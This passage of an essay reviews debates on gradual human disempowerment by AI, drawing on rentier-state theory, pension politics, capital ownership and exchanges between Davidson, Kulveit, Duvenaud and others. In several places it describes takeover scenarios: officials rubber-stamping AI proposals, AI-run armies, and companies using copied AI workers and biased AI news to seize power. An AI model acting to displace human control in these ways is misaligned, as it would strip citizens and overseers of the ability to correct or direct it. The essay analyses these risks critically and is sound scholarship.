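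The ruling family remained the final authority, however, and in May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis had kept up a real political life for decades while paying almost nothing towards the state, which counts against the idea that untaxed people stop caring about politics. But the emir put none of his oil revenue at risk by closing parliament, which supports the argument that states stop serving citizens they don't need.

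Material benefits can also shrink. Government jobs are the main way Gulf monarchies share oil wealth with their citizens, but growing populations and tighter budgets have left many young people without one. *When rentier patronage breaks down* (Hertog, 2025) describes these people as a new social class. They must compete with low-paid migrants for private-sector work, and Hertog links their exclusion to unrest in the region since the late 2000s. Some labour organisations that represent them have begun to show solidarity with the migrants.

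Those migrants are hard to reconcile with premise 1. Gulf economies depend heavily on their work, yet they cannot vote, and employers or governments can send them home. Citizens do less of the work and receive far more from the state. Like the Russian serfs, the migrants show that a state can need people without serving them. The treatment of citizens is more hopeful, as it shows that a government may share its wealth with people because they belong to the country, even when it could hire others to do their jobs.

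### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine develop the comparison with oil much further than Kulveit and colleagues. They start from a claim close to premise 1, that powerful organisations look after people who bring in money or can threaten their hold on power, and apply it to companies as well as governments. Once AI could replace workers, neither would earn much from investing in people, a loss of incentive that Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse.

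One reply is that people will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine accept that parents may want them, but argue that the government would no longer have an economic reason to fund schools. They make the same point about other jobs that depend on public money or workers' disposable income. This is a sound answer to the claim that such jobs would protect people, but it assumes that governments fund schools mainly for the economic return, and Paglayan's history of schooling suggests that rulers have had other reasons.

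*Gradual Disempowerment* also proposes a warning sign based on government revenue. It estimates that oil supplies about 30 percent of revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, far more than corporate tax supplies in the average OECD country, and argues that the resource curse is taking hold once AI-related taxes reach similar shares. But Norway is also the paper's example of a country that escaped the curse, so a share of that size cannot be a reliable sign of trouble. It would be more useful to watch whether the government still depends on people for the rest of its revenue.

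They answer the Norwegian example by arguing that few countries could repeat it. They quote the economist Steinar Holden, who doubted how far other countries could copy Norway because it had a stable democracy, an honest bureaucracy and a working legal system before it found oil. They add that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row. This is a fair warning for weak democracies, but it gives less reason to expect trouble in countries with institutions like Norway's. For those countries, the better objection is that Norway still needed its workers.

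Oman is a different problem for Drago and Laine because its government provided welfare without being democratic. They reply that the threat of revolt doesn't change a ruler's incentives, and that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can later withdraw them. They also expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to let governments detect and defeat nearly any uprising. But child deaths in Oman kept falling for decades after the Dhofar insurgency ended, which weakens the point about withdrawal. The point about surveillance and drones is stronger, but it depends on automating the security forces, which no state has yet done.

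### How AI differs from oil

Oil revenue replaces taxes on citizens, but even the richest oil state needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders or demand something in return. AI could eventually do this work as well as supply the revenue. A ruler who had both would not need the cooperation of these workers, which every Gulf monarch still needs.

Oil also runs out or loses its market. Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 programme aims to build up other businesses before that happens, and Drago and Laine note that the kingdom has tried to reform its treatment of women at the same time. A government that expects to need its people's skills in 20 years has a reason to invest in them now. Governments that rely on AI face no such deadline, since AI is not a finite resource and can keep improving.

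In other respects AI looks less dangerous than oil. Many oil states were already autocracies when oil revenue arrived, or had barely begun to build institutions. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, where parties, courts and regular elections were in place long before AI. Masi and Ricciuti's findings suggest that having such institutions beforehand matters a great deal. China, the other main developer of advanced AI, has no comparable protection.

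AI profits also don't fit Beblawi's definition of rent, because they need not come from abroad and they go to companies before any reach the state. A ruler with a national oil company can collect its income directly, but a government that wants a share of AI profits has to pass a tax and enforce it against domestic firms that can afford lobbyists and good lawyers. Legislators and courts therefore have a part in raising the money, although the companies also gain power over the government.

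The companies can also move their profits. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational firms already avoid tax by transferring ownership of digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. They propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models that governments would collect where customers use them, so even a country with no AI companies could raise revenue. Businesses would not pay the tax on AI they use to make other products, so the revenue would depend largely on what households could afford to buy. This would give governments some reason to keep their citizens prosperous, but only while households had money that the state hadn't given them.

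## Would votes, wealth or aligned AI keep people in power?

People who could no longer earn a wage could still vote, and some would own shares or land. According to premise 4, neither votes nor property would keep a government responsive for long. The most detailed challenge comes from Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power. He calls his *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* very rough, but Kulveit and some coauthors answered it at length in the comments.

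### Retired voters

Retirees do little paid work and cost the state a lot, so they are a good test of whether votes can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. So far votes have protected them well. Brunskill (2026) reports in *Grey power politics* that people of retirement age made up 26 percent of New Zealand's electorate in 2023 but only 21 percent of its adults. The country's Treasury warns that the universal pension could cost 8 percent of national output by 2065. Even so, the Labour and New Zealand First parties oppose any change to who qualifies, which makes it hard for their rivals to raise the pension age.

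In Britain, Keir Starmer's popularity first collapsed after he cut a winter fuel payment to pensioners. When Andy Burnham was about to replace him as prime minister in June 2026, his first promise was to keep the "triple lock", which raises the state pension each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest. In 2017, older voters facing a possible tax on property wealth to fund social care helped deprive Theresa May of her majority. An article in The Political Quarterly gives the 2017 example but expresses doubt that retirees share a wider view of how to run the economy.

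Vlandas argues in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia* (2023) that these voters differ from others because they are outside the labour market. They care less than workers do about unemployment and growth, and they punish governments that cut pensions. Governments in ageing countries have come to spend more on pensions and less on education and families, and Vlandas thinks their economies grow more slowly as a result. If he is right, elected governments accept slower growth to favour people they don't need over the future workers they do need, which is a problem for premise 4.

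But retirees may owe some of this protection to workers. A government that abolished elections to stop paying pensions would also face workers, who could strike or withhold their taxes. Workers have a selfish reason to side with pensioners, since they might otherwise have to support their own parents. Pensioners can also say that they earned their pensions through decades of work, and many workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Neither would be true of a generation that had never worked. Retirees are good evidence that individual voters can have influence without being useful to the state, but elections have never been tested in a country where hardly any voter was useful.

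Elections might also continue but matter less. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi how this could happen. Qureshi doubted that a country like the United States would take away voting rights that people had spent decades fighting for, and Hadshar agreed. In her scenario, political parties choose their candidates with the help of AI systems that favour people friendly to big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers the best state payments wins. Voters get richer and don't object, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

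Pensioners' victories fit Hadshar's account of relative disempowerment well. They have mostly been about pensions, heating bills and care costs, the kind of thing voters could still win under that account.

### Owning the machines

Davidson argues that people would keep their economic power even if they lost their wages. If machines do all the work, all income comes from capital, and people own the capital. They could have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition would push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems, because they are easy to copy, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50 percent. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, also expect most people to become much better off as wages collapse, because people also earn income from investments. They were writing for Mechanize, a company that sells training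 environments to AI laboratories.

Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much of this capital. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that today's inequalities could then become permanent, because people who start with little could no longer work their way up. Davidson proposes that the state give everyone money from AI taxes, make them invest it, and let them spend only the returns. This would improve on a basic income because people's income wouldn't depend on the government agreeing to pay them again each year.

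In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud used English history to explain why he thinks ownership is fragile. Before the Industrial Revolution, the aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth. He believes it even became slightly poorer in absolute terms. Kings, who once held absolute power, became figureheads.

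The monarchy is a poor example of gradual change. Kulveit also used it in his reply to Davidson. Another commenter objected that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after they defied Parliament, and that later kings gave up powers with those precedents in mind. The aristocracy is a better example, because it could fall behind without anyone confiscating its estates. But it fell behind by owning the wrong assets, and Davidson's investors would have AI to help them choose the right ones.

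Duvenaud answers that advice doesn't help people who can't buy the shares. In the interview, released in January 2026, he pointed out that ordinary investors could not then directly buy shares in Anthropic or xAI, two of the biggest AI companies. They can buy shares once a company goes public, but private investors may have captured much of its growth by then.

Owners may also lose control of what they own. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that owners who check every decision will lose out to owners who let their systems act alone, so many will choose to stop checking. Davidson sees no problem with that as long as the profits still come back to the owner. Kulveit replied that people can receive an income in name while having little say over it. Earlier British monarchs could decide how to spend tax revenue, but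 the king no longer can, although the tax authority still collects it in his name.

Kulveit also argued that people would depend more on the state to enforce their property rights once they had nothing else to live on. Davidson asked why, given that property already depends completely on the state. One of Kulveit's coauthors answered that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. This answer is convincing, and it also applies to Davidson's compulsory investments, since the legislature that set them up could later tax or freeze them.

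Guive Assadi, Mechanize's chief of staff, gives a reason to think property would be safe anyway. In *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026, he notes that the other 49 American states could seize everything in Alaska, worth about a trillion dollars. They could change the law, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they don't do it mainly because everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing. In a February 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *48*), he added that Russian industrial output fell by 80 percent after the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all the country's land and factories.

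Assadi wants AI systems to own property so that they share this fear. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that AI systems could agree to rob only those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that any AI system may itself become obsolete, so it would not want others to adopt that rule. He thinks his plan would work best if many kinds of AI developed gradually under the same laws as people. He still expects AI systems to end up with most of the world's property. Even if governments take his advice, he puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 to 10 percent.

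Assadi's argument is about AI systems robbing people, and it is weaker when a state does the robbing. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* points out that confiscation ruins an economy today because people won't work hard for wealth they expect to lose. Obedient AI systems would keep working. The protection Assadi describes therefore depends on AI systems having interests of their own, and AI alignment might remove it. A government could still hesitate if it needed the owners of AI companies and they feared being next, but it could reassure them by taking only from small shareholders. Assadi accepts that taking part of a group's property can be profitable. He thinks Thomas Jefferson's plan to pressure American Indians into selling most of their land made economic sense, though he doesn't defend it as just.

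### Everyone, or everyone except a few?

Davidson accepts much of the argument about states and agrees that power could pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. He doesn't accept that those people would then lose control too.

Suppose AI systems run a country's ministries, factories and army. Under power concentration, only the president and a few executives can still order these systems to change course. If everyone is disempowered, the president signs what the systems propose and could not stop them by refusing. Ordinary citizens might not notice the difference for years. But leaders who still control the systems could put things right if they could be made to want to, which is the difficulty, while leaders without that control could not do so even with good intentions.

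Davidson guesses that, if AI alignment succeeds, the disempowerment of all humans is a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He argues that only a few dozen people control the leading companies and dominant countries, and that they have strong selfish reasons not to compete so hard that they lose everything. He had spent a couple of days on the paper, so his ordering of the risks deserves more weight than the factor of ten.

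Kulveit replied that the person nominally in charge of a large institution is often closer to being its servant. He argued that if a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials will end up rubber-stamping the systems' proposals. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both officials and citizens to fight. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might foresee it and not mind. They might agree to let AI take over after a hundred years in return for wealth and power until then, and rivals would then feel pressure to make the same bargain.

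Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising. He imagined a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. In this scenario, neither side in a negotiation can check that the other's AI will keep a treaty, because a proper inspection would expose military and commercial secrets. People adopt beliefs that excuse whatever keeps them competitive, and buy AI systems that support those beliefs. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

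Duvenaud's forecast is closer to Davidson's than this exchange suggests. He told 80,000 Hours that the most likely course is gradual disempowerment followed by something faster, such as a coup, once much of the military is automated or people have lost touch with the state. In that case, the loss of leverage matters mainly because it leaves citizens unable to resist.

Hadshar thinks a small group could gain control without a coup. She imagines a company that suddenly gains the equivalent of millions of employees working around the clock. At present, anyone who wants to run Amazon or invade a country needs many people to cooperate, and some will refuse. It is also hard to turn money into labour, because people have particular skills and take a long time to raise. An AI company could copy its AI workers as fast as it could buy computing power. It could use them to sway public opinion and strike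 deals with rivals, while its leaders replaced their staff with AI systems loyal to them. People who relied on biased AI for their news might not realise what was happening.

She told Qureshi that this probably won't happen by accident, since powerful people already act strategically and would have a lot to gain. She also thinks it could be hard to reverse. Rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a government that dominated the whole world would have no rivals. Several governments might also use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world between them, if that proves technically possible.

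Power concentration is the better supported of the two outcomes. Premises 1 to 3 explain why rulers would need fewer people, but not why rulers would lose control of the systems that replaced those people. The state could still neglect its citizens under either outcome.

### Would good advice be enough?

Davidson is confident that leaders would stay in control, partly because they could ask a truthful AI system whether their policies will cost them their power, if AI alignment succeeds. Leaders are also few and deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement would risk losing the benefits of later ones, and AI could help them negotiate. He thinks citizens could benefit too, since governments would be easier to oversee if everyone had an AI system representing their political interests.

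He adds that handing decisions to AI may be good. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI system that shared their aims might govern better than they do. The state could then become more responsive to citizens even as they lost their economic leverage. This is possible, but citizens would have to trust that the aims of the system and of whoever controlled it wouldn't change. Without leverage, they would have no good way to take the decisions back.

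Duvenaud called AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but he told 80,000 Hours that it may not be enough. He said people can fail to coordinate even when they all see the danger, and that efforts to prevent the First World War helped to bring it on. But governments have also avoided wars that everyone feared, including a nuclear one. One of Duvenaud's co-authors added that even parties who want to cooperate may disagree about how to share the gains.

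Duvenaud's other reason is that governments may not let citizens have AI that is fully loyal to them. Almost everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help people build bombs, but a government might also object to AI that could organise an effective protest. It might keep the unrestricted systems for itself while everyone else used what Duvenaud called "hobbled civilian versions". This is the more serious problem for the argument about states, because a government that needs a productive workforce loses output by giving it worse tools, and would lose less as the workforce became less important.

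One of the paper's authors pointed out that leaders with access to the best advice might ignore it, as they often do now. Davidson replied that AI advisers were more likely to give too little warning of relative disempowerment than of everyone dying. This is a significant concession, because voters would find relative disempowerment the easiest outcome to overlook.

### Can it wait?

Davidson would leave most work on gradual disempowerment until later. People have to prepare in advance for an AI takeover or a coup, because by the time anyone noticed one, it might be too late to stop it. A gradual loss of influence would be visible as it happened, and by then people would understand it better and have powerful AI to help them respond.

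He is probably right that people would notice mass unemployment and a collapse in wage taxes, but they might notice only after losing the means to respond. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* suggests that industrialisation gave ordinary people unusual leverage by bringing them together in cities and large workplaces, where they could organise. That leverage would weaken with each role that AI took over. According to Duvenaud, people have a lot of influence now but are bad at coordinating globally, and by the time AI makes them better at it, they may have little influence left.

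Mowshowitz notes that "gradual" disempowerment may take only a few years, and he thinks people could pass the point of no return long before the worst effects appear. He agrees with the paper's overall thesis but not with its emphasis on tax. He thinks governments have had to take account of people mainly because people could rebel or stop working.

Davidson's advice therefore suits some measures better than others. A legislature can set the size of a basic income once it knows how far wages have fallen. Limits on automating the police and the army are more urgent, because a government that already had automated forces would have less to fear from rejecting the limits.

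Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy:

- **Measurement.** Researchers would track how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and government. Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do after finding a problem.
- **Limits on AI's influence.** Governments would tax AI revenue progressively, require human oversight of important decisions and restrict AI ownership of assets. Mowshowitz expects competition between countries to undermine such rules, and thinks human overseers who don't understand a decision will simply approve it.
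- **Stronger human influence.** This would include faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests.
- **Research on whole societies.** The aim would be to learn how to keep institutions serving people when they contain both humans and AI systems, a problem the paper calls "ecosystem alignment".

*Gradual Disempowerment* says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process it describes. Of its proposals, AI delegates come closest to answering Duvenaud's worry about hobbled systems. But delegates would help only if citizens had a legal right to ones that would work for them against the government, and citizens are more likely to win that right while the government still needs them.
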